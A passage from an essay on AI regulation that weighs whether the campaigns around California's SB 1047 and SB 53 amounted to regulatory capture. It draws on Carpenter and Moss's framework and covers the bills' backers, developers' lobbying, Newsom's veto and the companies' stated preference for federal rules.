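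Much of the suspicion fell on Dan Hendrycks. An affiliate of his nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored the bill. He advised xAI, according to Fortune, and his center received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism (EA). That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and parts of it focus on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. When someone listed the organizations backing the bill that had ties to EA, Garry Tan of Y Combinator responded, "EA just doing EA things."

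The funding shows that the center's supporters cared about catastrophic risk, as they said openly. That concern would help explain why they wanted the bill, but they would not have earned anything from it. The connection with xAI is more interesting because it linked a leading supporter of the bill to an OpenAI competitor. But the bill would have been a poor way to help xAI. It would have covered Grok-3, and a young company would probably have had more work to do to comply than a rival that already had a safety policy.

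Auditors would have had a more direct interest, because the compulsory yearly audits would have created customers for a small industry that was just beginning to form. Anyone who planned to sell the audits while lobbying to require them would have had a conflict of interest and should have disclosed it. But an Assembly committee added the requirement only in June, so it probably wasn't the reason for the campaign. The market would also have been small at first, since the bill would have covered only a handful of developers.

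### Can a veto be capture?

Companies can also use their influence to weaken or block regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They write that industry now probably pushes to reduce regulation considerably more often than to expand it. Supporters of SB 1047 could say that corrosive capture happened in California, where the governor vetoed the bill after large companies and their trade associations asked him to.

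There is much better evidence that large developers wanted the bill defeated than that they wanted it passed. Their letters and their lobbyists' registrations are public. They also gained from the bill's defeat, since they avoided audits, new liability and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. If the advantages that incumbents would have had under the bill suggest capture, the advantages they got from its defeat are at least as suspicious.

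It is harder to show that the lobbying caused the veto. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill ignored smaller models that might be dangerous, which was not the industry's complaint. Eight Democratic members of Congress, many founders and several prominent researchers had also asked him to veto the bill or argued against it. Newsom had to answer to voters for his veto, and Carpenter and Moss write that decisions by elected officials are less likely to meet their definition than those by an agency that quietly stops enforcing the law.

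In his veto message, Newsom praised other AI bills the legislature had sent him that year, which dealt with misinformation, deepfakes, online privacy and threats to infrastructure. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's letter had suggested that states work on deepfakes and bias in hiring and leave frontier models to the federal government. The overlap might reflect the company's influence, but many people with no connection to OpenAI were also worried about deepfakes in 2024.

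The companies' preference for federal rules is a better test of their intentions. A developer that sells its models nationwide may sincerely prefer following one law to following fifty, but it may also be trying to avoid regulation by having a weak federal rule replace stronger state ones. Carpenter and Moss describe how two federal agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federally chartered banks and savings institutions, which left those lenders with fewer rules to follow.

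OpenAI said that it supported federal regulation and named three bills it had endorsed. According to its letter, the bills would have given the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widened access to research resources and paid for AI education. None of these measures would require developers to test their models or make them liable for releasing dangerous ones. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* proposed asking OpenAI whether it would support a federal bill that was otherwise identical to SB 1047. The essay also quoted Max Tegmark, who asked Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who signed the letter, to list the specific rules he wanted. A clear answer would have made it easier to tell whether the company objected to the duties themselves or only to California imposing them.

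Anthropic agreed that, in theory, federal agencies might handle these risks best, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. It suggested that California could use federal guidance in its own rules. The bill would have covered both companies, and both preferred federal action, so commercial interests alone can't explain why they reached different conclusions about it.

### The argument over SB 53

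In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without the reservations it had expressed about SB 1047. It still preferred federal regulation, but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In Anthropic's view, the new bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had been a problem in SB 1047. The company had asked for a similar approach in July 2024.

The charge of regulatory capture is stronger for SB 53, a later state law on frontier models, than for SB 1047, because Anthropic, a large developer, openly supported SB 53 and was already doing much of what it required. But SB 53's $500 million revenue test makes it a poor way to block young competitors.

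Anthropic could also benefit if a mild law removed the pressure for a strict one. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the federal commission that regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it could protect the railroads from harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, though historians have often cited it as proof of regulatory capture.

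The same caution applies to SB 53. The developers that supported it may have believed a modest law was right, and SB 1047's defeat had shown how hard it was to pass anything stronger. Their next actions would be better evidence. If they used SB 53 to argue that California needs no audits or liability rules, even after their own disclosures revealed serious dangers, Olney's letter would be a fair comparison.
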